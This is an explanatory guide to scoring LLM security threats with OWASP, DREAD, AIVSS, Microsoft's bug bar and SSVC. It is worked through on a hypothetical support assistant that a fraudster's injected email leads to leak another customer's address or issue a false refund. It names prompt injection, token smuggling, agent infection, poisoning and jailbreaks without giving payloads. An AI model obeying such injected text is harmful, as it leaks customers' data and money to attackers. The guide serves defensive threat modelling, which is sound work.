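| Skill level | No technical skills 1; some 3; advanced computer user 5; network and programming skills 6; security penetration skills 9 | 3: a fraudster who has read about prompt injection |
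| Motive | Low or no reward 1; possible reward 4; high reward 9 | 4: a stranger's address may be worth something |
| Opportunity | Full access or expensive resources needed 0; special access 4; some access 7; none 9 | 9: an email account is enough |
| Size of the group | Developers or system administrators 2; intranet users 4; partners 5; authenticated users 6; anonymous internet users 9 | 9: anyone can write |
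| Ease of discovery | Practically impossible 1; difficult 3; easy 7; automated tools exist 9 | 7: a few trial emails would reveal it |
| Ease of exploit | Theoretical 1; difficult 3; easy 5; automated tools exist 9 | 5: the same email works nearly every time |
| Awareness | Unknown 1; hidden 4; obvious 6; public knowledge 9 | 6: prompt injection is well known, but nobody has published this flaw |
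| Intrusion detection | Active detection 1; logged and reviewed 3; logged without review 8; not logged 9 | 8: the company keeps logs that nobody reads |

The scores add up to 51, so the likelihood is 51 ÷ 8 = 6.4.

The four technical impact factors are loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability. Loss of accountability measures how hard it would be to trace the attack to a person.

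| Factor | Options and scores | Email-disclosure threat |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Minimal non-sensitive data 2; minimal critical or extensive non-sensitive data 6; extensive critical data 7; all data 9 | 7: the attacker can request many customers' addresses |
| Integrity | Minimal data, slightly corrupt 1 or seriously corrupt 3; extensive data, slightly corrupt 5 or seriously corrupt 7; all data totally corrupt 9 | 1: the attacker dictates part of a reply |
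| Availability | Minimal secondary services 1; minimal primary or extensive secondary services 5; extensive primary services 7; all services 9 | 0: the service keeps running |
| Accountability | Fully traceable 1; possibly traceable 7; completely anonymous 9 | 7: the email provider may know who opened the account |

The technical impact is 15 ÷ 4 = 3.75. OWASP lists no option for "no loss", but the scale starts at 0, and Moia and colleagues also use 0 in their ratings.

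An average below 3 is low, from 3 to below 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high. The matrix then gives the severity:

| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| High impact | Medium | High | Critical |
| Medium impact | Low | Medium | High |
| Low impact | Note | Low | Medium |

The email-disclosure threat has high likelihood and medium impact, so its severity is high, the same label as in CVSS. The team can record the twelve scores as a string, `349975687107`, as Moia and colleagues do.

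The accountability factor matters more here than it should. If the company could trace every sender, its score would fall from 7 to 1, the impact would fall to 2.25 (low), and the threat's severity would become medium, even though customers would lose the same addresses. Traceability may deter a fraudster, but that is a reason to lower the likelihood rather than the impact.

### Adding the business impact

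Moia and colleagues left out OWASP's four business factors because they vary from one company to another. The support team is rating only its own company, so it can fill them in:

| Factor | Options and scores | Email-disclosure threat |
|---|---|---|
| Financial damage | Less than the cost of the fix 1; minor effect on annual profit 3; significant effect 7; bankruptcy 9 | 3 |
| Reputation damage | Minimal 1; loss of major accounts 4; loss of goodwill 5; brand damage 9 | 5 |
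| Non-compliance | Minor violation 2; clear violation 5; high-profile violation 7 | 5 |
| Privacy violation | One individual 3; hundreds of people 5; thousands 7; millions 9 | 7: a long campaign could expose thousands of customers |

The average is 5.0. OWASP tells analysts who have good business information to use this figure instead of the technical impact, and the threat remains high. If the team expected the leak to make national news, it might choose "brand damage" and "high-profile violation", which would raise the average to 6.5 and the threat to critical.

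Using business impact instead of technical impact can also lower a rating. In OWASP's example, a flaw with medium likelihood has a technical impact of 7.25 but a business impact of 2.25, so its severity falls from high to low.

Unlike CVSS, this method can distinguish a false refund of $20 from one of $20,000. But if the larger sum raises the financial damage score only from 1 to 3, the average rises by half a point.

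### Six critical threats

Moia and colleagues rated all 52 of their threats with the likelihood and technical impact factors. Six came out critical, 19 high, 18 medium and nine low. They had rated none critical with CVSS.

| Critical threat | Likelihood | Technical impact | CVSS 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution through the model's output | 6.8 | 9.0 | 8.3 (high) |
| Agent infection, where hostile text spreads between agents | 7.1 | 7.3 | 7.5 (high) |
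| Exploited model dependencies | 6.8 | 7.3 | 7.5 (high) |
| Multi-stage exploit, where a small planted instruction leads the model to a larger one | 6.8 | 7.3 | 7.5 (high) |
| API key theft | 7.1 | 6.3 | 5.8 (medium) |
| Token wasting, where someone runs up the victim's bill | 6.8 | 6.0 | 6.9 (medium) |

The score strings explain much of the difference. In CVSS, Moia and colleagues rated all six threats as having high attack complexity and requiring user interaction, both of which lower the score. OWASP has no factor for user interaction, and difficulty is only part of an average of eight factors. OWASP also has factors for motive and accountability, which CVSS leaves out, and all six threats score 9 on both.

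API key theft and token wasting are rated critical only because of the accountability factor. Without it, their impact scores would fall to 5.3 and 5.0 respectively, and both threats would be rated high. Token wasting's impact score is exactly 6.0, the minimum for a critical rating.

Moia and colleagues point out that OWASP's finer scale allows more precise estimates but also leaves more room for disagreement. They chose CVSS, which they found more objective, for their four worked scenarios.

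### How the bands reorder threats

OWASP describes risk as likelihood times impact, but the final label comes from the matrix. Moia and colleagues also multiplied the two averages and found that the labels did not always follow the products:

| Threat | Likelihood | Technical impact | Product | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibiting capabilities, where planted text stops the model from giving useful results | 5.75 (medium) | 5.75 (medium) | 33.1 | Medium |
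| User data exfiltration | 6.5 (high) | 3.75 (medium) | 24.4 | High |

Inhibiting capabilities scores a quarter of a point below the high band for both likelihood and impact, but the matrix uses only the bands, so the narrow gap doesn't affect its severity rating. User data exfiltration scores well below the high band for impact but just reaches it for likelihood.

Suppose a second analyst rated inhibiting capabilities one option higher on motive ("possible reward" instead of "low or no reward") and on integrity ("seriously" instead of "slightly" corrupt data). The threat would then score 6.1 for likelihood and 6.25 for impact, and move from medium straight to critical. Raising the same two factors by one option would leave user data exfiltration at high.

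Such reversals can happen over a wide range. The product of two medium averages can be almost 36, while that of a high and a medium average can be as low as 18, so any product between those figures can carry either label.

Ranking threats by the product of the two averages wouldn't necessarily be better. The scores put options in order, but nothing shows that an 8 is twice as bad as a 4, so multiplying them implies precision they don't have. The team would do better to write both averages beside the label and discuss any threat within a quarter point of a boundary.

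### What averaging hides

Averaging the impact scores can produce a low rating even when one kind of loss is total. If an attack discloses all the company's data but does no other damage, and the company can trace the attacker, the scores might be 9 for confidentiality, 0 for integrity, 0 for availability and 1 for accountability. Their average is 2.5, which is low, so the matrix can't rate the attack above medium, however likely it is.

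Three of the threats that Moia and colleagues rated received low overall ratings despite scoring 9 for confidentiality: extracting memorised data, inferring people's personal attributes, and copying a model through queries. All three were rated medium under CVSS.

By contrast, they rated reverse engineering of a model on a device as high. It scores the same 9 for confidentiality, but it also scores 9 for accountability because nobody can trace the attacker, which raises its impact to 4.5. The owner loses a model whether someone copies it through queries or takes it from a phone, but the ratings are two labels apart, partly because only the query attack is traceable.

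Averaging can also hide an obstacle that would stop an attack. An attacker has to find a weakness before using it, but a weakness that is practically impossible to discover (1) still averages 8.0 for likelihood if every other factor scores 9.

OWASP lets analysts change the weights, so the support team could give confidentiality double weight. A simpler precaution is to write the highest single loss score next to the average and have someone review every threat where that score is 9.

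### Whose skill the skill factor measures

OWASP's skill factor rates how technically skilled the *attackers* are, so a more skilled group raises the likelihood. Many people have read it as the skill an attack *needs*, which would reverse the scale, because more people can carry out an easy attack.

Contributors to OWASP's archived wiki repeatedly reversed each other's edits to the skill level factor, then began discussing it in 2018. One imagined an exploit so simple that a baby could use it to collect credit card numbers. The official scale gives the baby a skill level of 1, which lowers the rating of a very dangerous flaw. Another contributor replied that "ease of exploit" already covers simplicity, and that the same bug is a greater risk in a system that foreign governments attack than in entertainment software that doesn't interest them. OWASP now refuses edits that change the skill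 level factor and refers dissatisfied readers to other methods.

The official reading is better because the other counts an attack's difficulty twice, but the choice affects the ranking. Moia and colleagues gave all six critical threats a 9 for skill, the score for attackers who can break into systems professionally. If the attacks require that much skill, the other reading would turn each 9 into a 1 and lower each threat's likelihood by one point, leaving only API key theft and agent infection as critical.

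The likelihood score for a jailbreak that needs no technical skill would rise from 6.4 to 6.8, while the score for code execution would fall to 5.8. For the email-disclosure threat, the other reading raises likelihood to 7.1 at most, so the label stays the same.

The team should also score every factor for the same group of attackers. When Moia and colleagues rate code execution, they combine professional skill with the score for all anonymous internet users, but few internet users have that skill. OWASP recommends rating the worst-case attacker, which means choosing one group rather than the highest score for each factor.

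### Ratings for different stakeholders

The business impact of a threat depends on whose business it affects. *Mapping LLM Security Landscapes* (Pankajakshan, Biswal et al., 2024) adapts the OWASP method for three groups: developers who fine-tune a model, developers who call someone else's model, and end users. It lists which groups each of ten LLM threats concerns. Prompt injection concerns all three, model theft concerns only the developers who fine-tune, and over-reliance concerns only the end users.

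The paper leaves the ratings in this general list blank for readers to fill in. It therefore shows who should consider a threat, but not how its severity differs between the groups. The only worked ratings are for two threats to a fictional university assistant, from the viewpoint of the developers who fine-tune it:

| | Prompt injection | Training data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 6.75 | 4.25 |
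| Technical impact | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Business impact | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Average of the two impacts | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Published severity | High | Medium |
| Severity if business impact replaces technical impact | Critical | High |

Pankajakshan and colleagues average the two impacts, although OWASP says to replace one with the other. Following OWASP's rule would raise both threats by one severity label. A university using this example as a template should decide which rule to use before comparing threats.

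The support team can score the email-disclosure threat from three viewpoints to see how its rating can differ. The likelihood stays at 6.4, and only the business factors change. One viewpoint is that of the customer hiding from a former partner. She would have to move house, so the team reads "annual profit" as her annual income.

| Viewpoint | Financial | Reputation | Non-compliance | Privacy | Average | Severity |
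|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of the base model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Medium |
| Support company | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5.0 | High |
| Customer in hiding | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | Medium |

The customer has the most to lose, but the threat rates lower for her than for the company. Two of the factors don't apply to a private person, and a violation that affects one individual gets the lowest score on the privacy factor.

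OWASP lets analysts choose other factors and suggests adding loss of life for a military application. If the team replaces reputation and non-compliance with personal safety, scored at 9, the customer's average rises to 6.3 and the threat becomes critical. The team has to make this change deliberately, because the standard factors describe harm to a company.

### DREAD and why Microsoft dropped it

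DREAD is an older method that averages the scores for the five factors in its name: damage, reproducibility (how easily an attacker can repeat the attack), exploitability (how little effort the attack takes), affected users, and discoverability (how easily someone can find the weakness). According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026), it began with Jason Taylor of Microsoft's Internet Explorer team. Howard and LeBlanc published it in a book in 2003.

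Shostack + Friends Blog's *The DREAD Pirates* explains why Microsoft stopped using DREAD. Raters disagreed, especially in the middle of the scale, because nothing distinguished a 6 from a 7. Yet a team might fix everything above 6.5, so one point on one factor could determine whether it fixed a flaw. Shostack (2019), in *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, describes how this leads to bargaining, with someone asking to lower discoverability from 7 to 6 so that the total falls just below the line for "critical".

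Discoverability caused a further problem because a flaw that nobody knows about might score 1 one day and 10 the next, after someone publishes it. Microsoft could therefore give a flaw a modest DREAD score and still need an urgent update when an outsider reported it. In practice, it had two rating systems that repeatedly gave conflicting ratings. It switched to a "bug bar", which sets the severity of each type of flaw in advance.

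The OWASP method has a similar weakness in its awareness factor. If someone published a guide to inhibiting capabilities, awareness could rise from 6 to 9, which alone would move the threat from medium to high. CVSS base scores avoid this because they are calculated as if the attacker already knows about the flaw.

Shostack + Friends Blog also objects that DREAD rates severity but ignores how much work a fix takes, so a team may overlook a moderate flaw that it could remove in minutes. OWASP, by contrast, holds that fixing minor risks does little for overall security, even when the fixes are easy. For the support company, a one-line change that limits the order lookup would be worth making under either view.

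### Fifty attacks on educational LLMs

Researchers still use DREAD. Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Educational LLMs*, used it to rate 50 attacks on LLMs in schools and universities. They allowed only five scores for each factor (0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10) and defined each one, which partly answers the complaint about telling a 6 from a 7. The support team can use their definitions for the email-disclosure threat:

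| Factor | What scores 5 | What scores 10 | Email-disclosure threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Biased or misleading output | Disruption, financial loss or disinformation | 7.5, their score for disclosing personal information |
| Reproducibility | Several steps and in-depth knowledge of the model | A single step, or no internal knowledge | 10 |
| Exploitability | Specialised skills or tools | Public tools or information, or no skill | 10 |
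| Affected users | A group | Everyone | 2.5 for one customer; 10 for all |
| Discoverability | In-depth knowledge of the model | Simple prompts or trial and error | 10 |

The average is 8.0 if the team counts one customer as affected and 9.5 if it counts all of them. Zahid and colleagues choose the highest possible score when an attack can affect different numbers of people, so under their rule the average is 9.5, or critical.

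Zahid and colleagues rated four attacks critical, 32 high, 14 medium and none low. The top four, each scoring 9.0, were token smuggling (disguising forbidden words to get them past a filter), adversarial prompts, direct injection and multi-step jailbreaks. They acknowledge that their scores are subjective and lack empirical support.

Easy attacks tend to score higher than harmful ones because three of DREAD's five factors measure ease, while damage counts for only a fifth of the total. Direct injection scores 5 for damage and 10 for every other factor. Ransomware, model theft and supply-chain attacks each score 10 for damage but 7.0 overall, while inferring someone's personal attributes scores 2.5 for damage but 8.5 overall.

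DREAD's factors may also overlap. In Zahid and colleagues' table, 33 of the 50 attacks score the same for reproducibility as for exploitability, so the average may count much the same quality twice. Zahid and colleagues nevertheless call the five components independent, and eSecurity Planet's *Which Threat Risk Model Is Right for Your Organization?* quotes a defence of DREAD that none of them are highly correlated.

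One published DREAD score is also wrong. Zahid and colleagues say that ransomware would score 9.5, and become critical, if criminals could rent ready-made tools that raised its reproducibility to 10. With the other scores in their table, the average would be (10 + 10 + 5 + 10 + 5) ÷ 5 = 8.0, which is still rated high. A team that has to use DREAD should record all five scores so that colleagues can check the arithmetic, and compare damage separately before deciding what to fix.

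## Use ratings designed for AI systems

CVSS, the OWASP Risk Rating and DREAD have no factor for how much a program may do without a person's approval. This can determine whether a hostile email causes an agent such as the support assistant to send an odd reply or make a payment. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adds ten factors of this kind to a CVSS score. Microsoft and Google instead classify AI flaws by what an attacker gains. The SSVC method replaces the score with a decision about how soon to act.

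### The AIVSS formula

AIVSS rates flaws in AI agents. Version 0.8 was released on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). It is based on the idea that an agent's abilities make an ordinary software flaw worse. In OWASP's example, SQL injection is dangerous in a reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

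The analyst starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score. OWASP rules out version 3.1 scores because the two versions' metrics aren't directly comparable. The AIVSS formula needs the base score but not a published CVE, although Spektion, a security vendor, writes that AIVSS depends on both. A team can calculate the base score for a hypothetical threat.

The analyst then gives each of ten factors a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column shows the support team's choices:

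| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Support assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only on non-critical tasks | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1: issues refunds and sends replies |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can change things, within tight limits | Broad and powerful, such as cloud administration | 0.5: a few fixed functions |
| Language | Structured input only | Plain language for questions, not actions | Plain language drives actions | 1: an email can lead to a refund |
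| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals | Uses broad signals to decide | 0.5: uses one email thread, documents and orders |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, with weak limits | 1: nothing checks the model's requests |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | No way to trace a decision | 0.5: logs show requests but not the reasons |
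| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions | 0.5: remembers one email thread |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited changes of role | Takes on roles freely | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Part of a complex group | 0 |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools, control flow or code | 0: the company runs the monthly retraining |

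The scores add up to 5.0, though some are debatable. For example, a colleague could give tools a 1 because the lookup account can read every customer's orders.

Two equations produce the result:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift is therefore a fraction of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, and the factors determine that fraction. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.5 if nobody has reported one. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because prompt injections are often written in plain language, so an attacker can turn a demonstration into an attack with little extra work.

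The mitigation factor is 1 for absent or weak defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that the team has tested under realistic conditions. The default is 1. The analyst rounds the result to the nearest tenth and uses the same severity bands as CVSS.

### With and without approval of refunds

The email-disclosure threat has a CVSS 4.0 base score of 8.8. With the default multipliers, the calculation is:

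Uplift = (10 − 8.8) × 0.50 × 0.97 = 0.582

AIVSS = (8.8 + 0.582) × 1 = 9.382, which rounds to 9.4

The threat moves from high to critical. If an employee has to approve every refund, and the team considers lookups and replies non-critical, autonomy falls from 1 to 0.5. No other factor changes, and the score falls to 9.3. Even this reduction is hard to justify, because approving refunds doesn't stop the assistant from sending a fraudster someone else's address.

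Approval should make more difference to the false refund. With low integrity impact and no other loss, its CVSS 4.0 base score is 6.9. The result depends on how the team records the approval step:

| | Email-disclosure threat | False refund |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 base score | 8.8 (high) | 6.9 (medium) |
| AIVSS without approval | 9.4 (critical) | 8.4 (high) |
| Approval lowers autonomy | 9.3 (critical) | 8.3 (high) |
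| Approval also counts as partial mitigation | Does not apply | 6.9 (medium) |
| Approval also counts as strong mitigation | Does not apply | 5.5 (medium) |

Treating employee approval as a mitigation lowers the refund score by up to 2.8 points more than treating it as reduced autonomy, which barely changes the score. Counting it both ways would credit the company twice for one control. The team should therefore leave autonomy at 1 and account for approval in the mitigation factor, after testing whether employees actually reject false refunds. If an employee approves 300 requests a day without reading them, approval should count as a partial mitigation at most.

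Neither factor suits a defence that removes a threat completely. If the program returned only the sender's own orders, the email-disclosure attack would fail, but rating the fix as a strong mitigation would still leave the score at 6.3. OWASP sets the lower limit at 0.67 because, it says, no mitigation can fully remove the risk that an agent's abilities add. But the formula applies that limit to the whole score, including the part from the underlying ordinary flaw. For such a fix, the team should rate the changed system again instead of using the mitigation factor.

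### What changed since version 0.5

Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* describes the earlier formula, which averaged the CVSS score with the agentic score and then applied the threat multiplier. For the email-disclosure threat, the same inputs would give (8.8 + 5.0) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 6.7. This would lower the threat from its CVSS rating of high to medium because the assistant was only moderately agentic.

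Version 0.8 corrects this, so that before mitigation the agentic factors can only raise a score. OWASP also revised its list of agentic risks and took in more than 1,000 public comments. But the same facts now give a score of 9.4 instead of 6.7, so a team that compares ratings from the two versions could easily mistake the effect of the new formula for a new danger.

The new formula has its own problem at the bottom of the scale. With the assistant's factor sum of 5.0 and the default multipliers, it simplifies to:

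AIVSS = 0.515 × CVSS base + 4.85

A flaw that does no harm has a CVSS score of 0 but would get an AIVSS score of 4.9, which is medium. The team should drop such flaws from its list before applying the AIVSS formula.

Under the same equation, if the team scores the factors once for the whole assistant and keeps the default multipliers, AIVSS ranks its threats in the same order as CVSS and roughly halves the gaps between them. OWASP says AIVSS can change a CVSS ranking considerably, but this happens only if the threats differ in their factor scores, threat multiplier or mitigation factor. For example, a strong mitigation would put the email-disclosure threat (6.3) below an unmitigated false refund (8.4). The ten factors may help a company with several agents decide which one needs attention first, but they are less useful to a team with one product.

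### Overlapping factors and weak validation

Several factors overlap. Almost any LLM agent takes instructions in plain language, varies in its output and can't fully explain its decisions, so it scores on language, non-determinism and opacity. OWASP rates opacity as 1 in all ten of its worked examples and autonomy as 1 in nine of them. A factor with the same value in every case raises all the scores but doesn't help rank the threats.

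The factors also overlap with CVSS 4.0. OWASP tells analysts rating impact on subsequent systems to include every system that a compromised agent can reach through its tools and other agents. The tools and multi-agent factors then count that reach again.

Some of the examples depart from OWASP's own definitions. In one, an employee poisons an agent's document store, and OWASP scores self-modification as 1 because the agent retrieves the poisoned text, even though retrieving a document doesn't change the agent's tools or code. In another, an attacker uses a faked identity to extort a chief executive, and the factor scores describe the attacker's deepfake software. If OWASP applies its own definitions this loosely, two analysts in an ordinary company will probably apply them even less consistently.

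AIVSS also bunches the examples at the top of the scale. CVSS rates three of the ten critical, three high, three medium and one low, while AIVSS rates seven critical and three high. The largest change, from 2.1 to 7.1, is for a flaw that lets an attacker gradually steer an online assistant into giving inaccurate answers. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent rather than patching the flaw. This is good advice, but a team could follow it without the score.

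OWASP describes the 0.67 limit as provisional until organisations report how well their mitigations work. In December 2025 it also surveyed expert contributors about which agentic risks were most severe, and it calls the result an external validation signal. However, contributors are hardly external, and the survey asked about categories of risk rather than testing whether the formula's scores match the harm from real attacks. The team can use the ten factors as a checklist of what makes its agent dangerous, but it has little reason to trust the score's decimal place, and OWASP itself says that a 9.4 and a 9.7 deserve the same priority.

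### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft's table for AI flaws is a bug bar, the kind of fixed list that replaced DREAD there. An analyst finds the type of flaw, checks a condition or two and reads off the severity, although Microsoft also takes ease of exploitation into account. Applied to the support assistant, the table as it stood in November 2024 gives these results:

| Threat to the support assistant | Closest entry in the table | Severity |
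|---|---|---|
| Email-disclosure threat | Prompt injection that takes another user's data with no user interaction | Critical |
| A customer gets the assistant to write abuse | Prompt injection that only changes the output | None: a content-related issue |
| Ratings teach the next model to approve false refunds | Poisoning of a model whose decisions affect other users | Critical |
| Someone copies the fine-tuned model through queries | Stealing of a confidential model | Critical |
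| A reply repeats personal details from an old ticket | Reconstruction of confidential training data | Important |
| A reply reveals the system prompt | Prompt extraction | Not in scope |

If the prompt injection needed a click from the victim, its severity would fall to "important", the next class down. The severity of training data leaks and model theft depends on how confidential the material is. Microsoft publishes its data classification in a separate table for online services.

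A table like this leaves less room for bargaining over severity than a score does, but it reflects its owner's priorities. The false refund has no obvious place in it, because the fraudster gets the company to pay him without taking anyone else's data or acting on behalf of another user. The poisoning entry is too broad, since any poisoning that affects other users counts as critical, even if the poisoned model only recommends the wrong product.

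The support team could write its own bug bar with a few lines about money. For example, it might rate an email that triggers a payment without approval as critical, or as important if the payment is below $50.

### Jailbreaks and bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report security flaws, so its rules show which flaws a company will pay for. Google opened a separate bounty for AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google lists rewards for abuse and security problems in a single table, and that jailbreaks and prompt injections as such are out of scope.

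Google, like Microsoft, considers who an attack harms. Dark Reading's *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products* reproduces the criteria Google published in 2023, under which the reward depends on the severity of the attack and the type of target. Google accepts reports of a prompt injection that the victim can't see and that changes the victim's account, but not of a jailbreak that produces forbidden text in the attacker's own session.

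Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains why the company left jailbreaks out of its bounty program. Most affect only the user's own session, which makes the harm to users hard to assess. Google also pays whoever reports a flaw first, and it is hard to tell whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same flaw. The second reason has no bearing on severity, so a team that copies the exclusion into its threat model would be adopting a rule based partly on how Google pays bounties.

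The first reason is weaker for an agent, because a fraudster can talk the support assistant into a refund within his own session and the company still loses money. The team should therefore ask who bears the loss, including the company itself, rather than whose session the attack takes place in.

Some jailbreaks also matter because of what the attacker does with the answer, such as planning a break-in elsewhere. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that on 30 June 2026 Anthropic proposed a shared framework, modelled on CVSS, for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Two of the companies that keep own-session jailbreaks out of their security ratings are therefore helping to build a separate rating for them. A separate rating seems sensible because a leaked address and a dangerous set of instructions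 harm different people and need different fixes.

### SSVC: a decision instead of a number

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The analyst answers a few multiple-choice questions, and a decision tree turns the answers into a priority. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* distinguishes between suppliers (who create fixes), deployers (who apply them) and coordinators (who handle reports) because each makes a different decision. The support company is both the supplier and the deployer of its assistant.

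The US agency CISA uses its own version, described in *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, with five inputs: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, its technical impact, whether attackers can automate the attack, how much the organisation's mission depends on the system, and the effect on public well-being. The outcomes are Track, Track*, Attend and Act. CISA recommends fixing Attend flaws sooner than standard update timelines and Act flaws as soon as possible.

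Version 0.8 of AIVSS doesn't use SSVC in its formula. OWASP says it is working with partners on a decision tree for agents that will translate severity bands into decisions. CERT/CC's *AIVSS* contains an unfinished draft of such a tree. None of the draft's three inputs is the AIVSS score, so the two methods aren't yet connected.

The support team can still take the email-disclosure threat through the draft:

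| Input | Choices | Email-disclosure threat |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | None; public proof of concept; active | Public proof of concept, because the definition includes any well-known method of attack |
| Agentic impact level | Copilot; specialist; prime mover | Specialist |
| Systemic impact | Contained; significant; critical | Significant: the leak would damage the company's reputation but not threaten its survival |

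The outcome is "out-of-cycle", which in SSVC generally means acting sooner than the next scheduled update. The draft lists four outcomes (defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle and immediate) but doesn't define them. If the company found that fraudsters were already using the attack, the outcome would become "immediate".

CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* uses a separate tree to derive the middle input from the agent's power to act, how far its surroundings influence it, and how predictable and traceable it is. If refunds don't need approval, the team might rate the assistant as "high leverage", "connected" and "uncertain", which makes it a "specialist". If they do, its power to act falls to "capable", but it is still a "specialist".

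Approval changes the level only if the team considers the assistant "opaque", meaning that its actions are hard to trace or reproduce. Approval then lowers the level from prime mover to specialist. Even so, the decision for the email-disclosure threat stays at out-of-cycle unless the team also raises the systemic impact to critical. In that case, approval changes the decision from immediate to out-of-cycle, although it does not prevent the leak.

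CERT/CC recommends setting the agentic level once for the whole system and reviewing it after major changes. This saves work but leaves few ways to tell one product's threats apart. Well-known methods exist for most attacks on LLMs, so the support assistant's threats will mostly share the same first two answers. The draft then rates contained threats "scheduled" and all others "out-of-cycle".

Two piles may be enough to plan the next month's work. The team can also change the priority given to each combination of answers, which CERT/CC's *Tree Customization* treats as a matter of the organisation's appetite for risk. A company that has already lost customers over a leak might mark every significant threat to personal data as immediate. Colleagues can see that choice more easily in the tree than in the weights of a formula.

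### Ranked lists

The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a new Top 10 for LLM applications on 2 September 2026, along with a standard for controlling agents. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* calls the list "community-driven" and "evidence-backed". How closely any such list reflects real attacks depends on how its makers weigh experts' votes against recorded incidents, so the team should check the method before using the ranking to set priorities.

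Incident records are incomplete. A company may record false refunds as ordinary fraud without noticing that an LLM approved them, and a customer whose address leaks may never find out. Flaws that researchers publish are easier to count than attacks that criminals keep secret. One type of incident may appear often only because many companies use the affected kind of product. A count also gives an embarrassing reply the same weight as a leak of a million records, unless someone adjusts for harm, and it can't include attacks on features that companies have only just released.

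Experts' rankings have a different weakness, which OWASP's work on agents illustrates. The AIVSS document lists ten risks in what it describes as descending order of expert-assessed severity. It also reports the contributors' survey and gives each risk a worked score. The three orders differ:

| Risk | Place in the list | Contributors' survey | Worked AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 1st | Upper middle | 9.9 |
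| Access control violation | 2nd | Highest | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 3rd | Among the lowest | 9.4 |
| Exploitation of agent orchestration | 4th | Upper middle | 10.0 |
| Insecure interaction with critical systems | 7th | Near the top | 9.2 |
| Manipulation of goals and instructions | 10th | Near the top | 7.1 |

The disagreement arises partly because a worked score describes one scenario, while the survey asked about a whole category. Goal manipulation scores only 7.1 because OWASP's scenario gives the agent no tools and has it produce inaccurate answers. In the support assistant, the same kind of manipulation could lead to a refund or a leaked address. The survey averages also spanned only 31% of the possible range, so a few more responses might have changed the order.

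## Adjust ratings to the scenario and the attack path

A published score or ranking describes a threat to a typical product. The support team needs to know how bad the threat is for its own assistant, and what an attacker would have to do first. The team can start by deleting the threats that can't occur.

### Delete the threats that cannot occur

Each field of the scenario string can rule threats out. For every threat that the team deletes from Moia and colleagues' catalogue, it should write down the reason and the change that would bring the threat back:

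| Threat | Why it can't occur | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering of the model | The model runs on a server | An app that contains the model |
| False updates in federated learning | Only the company trains the model | Joint training with other companies |
| Agent infection | There is only one agent | A second agent that reads the first one's output |
| Harmful database queries | The program writes every query itself | A feature that lets the model write queries |

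Removing threats that don't apply to a system can change the order of the list more than rescoring does. Harmful database queries have the highest CVSS score in the catalogue, and agent infection is rated critical under the OWASP method. If neither threat applies, a team that copied the published order would start with unnecessary work.

A threat may be left out of a threat model for reasons that don't rule it out in practice. In their 2025 threat model of a healthcare assistant, Nagaraja and Bahsi excluded poisoned training data because contracts with the model's supplier covered it. A contract settles who is responsible, but a backdoor could still harm patients. They also excluded attacks through fine-tuning because they used the model unchanged, which is a sound reason as long as the model isn't fine-tuned later.

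That no longer holds in Nagaraja and Bahsi's 2026 study of the same assistant, which allows for a fine-tuned model. They score model tampering, which includes poisoning, at 7.5, as high as any other attack in the study.

"Nobody would bother" is not a reason for deletion either. It is a judgement about likelihood, so it belongs in the rating.

### Rate the remaining threats again

Moia and colleagues rated their threats a second time for each of their four worked scenarios, and the CVSS scores moved in both directions:

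| Threat | Catalogue score | Scenario | Score in that scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution through the model's output | 8.3 | Mathematics application | 7.1 |
| Poisoned user feedback | 4.2 | Mathematics application | 5.4 |
| False updates in federated learning | 4.2 | Personal assistant | 5.9 |
| Time-consuming tasks | 5.3 | On-device chatbot | 4.2 |
| Token wasting (running up the victim's bill) | 6.9 | On-device chatbot | 4.8 |

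Impersonating a user scores 6.4 for the mathematics application in the cloud but 5.0 for the on-device chatbot. The paper's explanation is that an attacker can reach a cloud service from anywhere but needs physical access to a device. This explains the lower score for a stolen phone, but not for impersonation through malware, which also scores 5.0 and doesn't need physical access.

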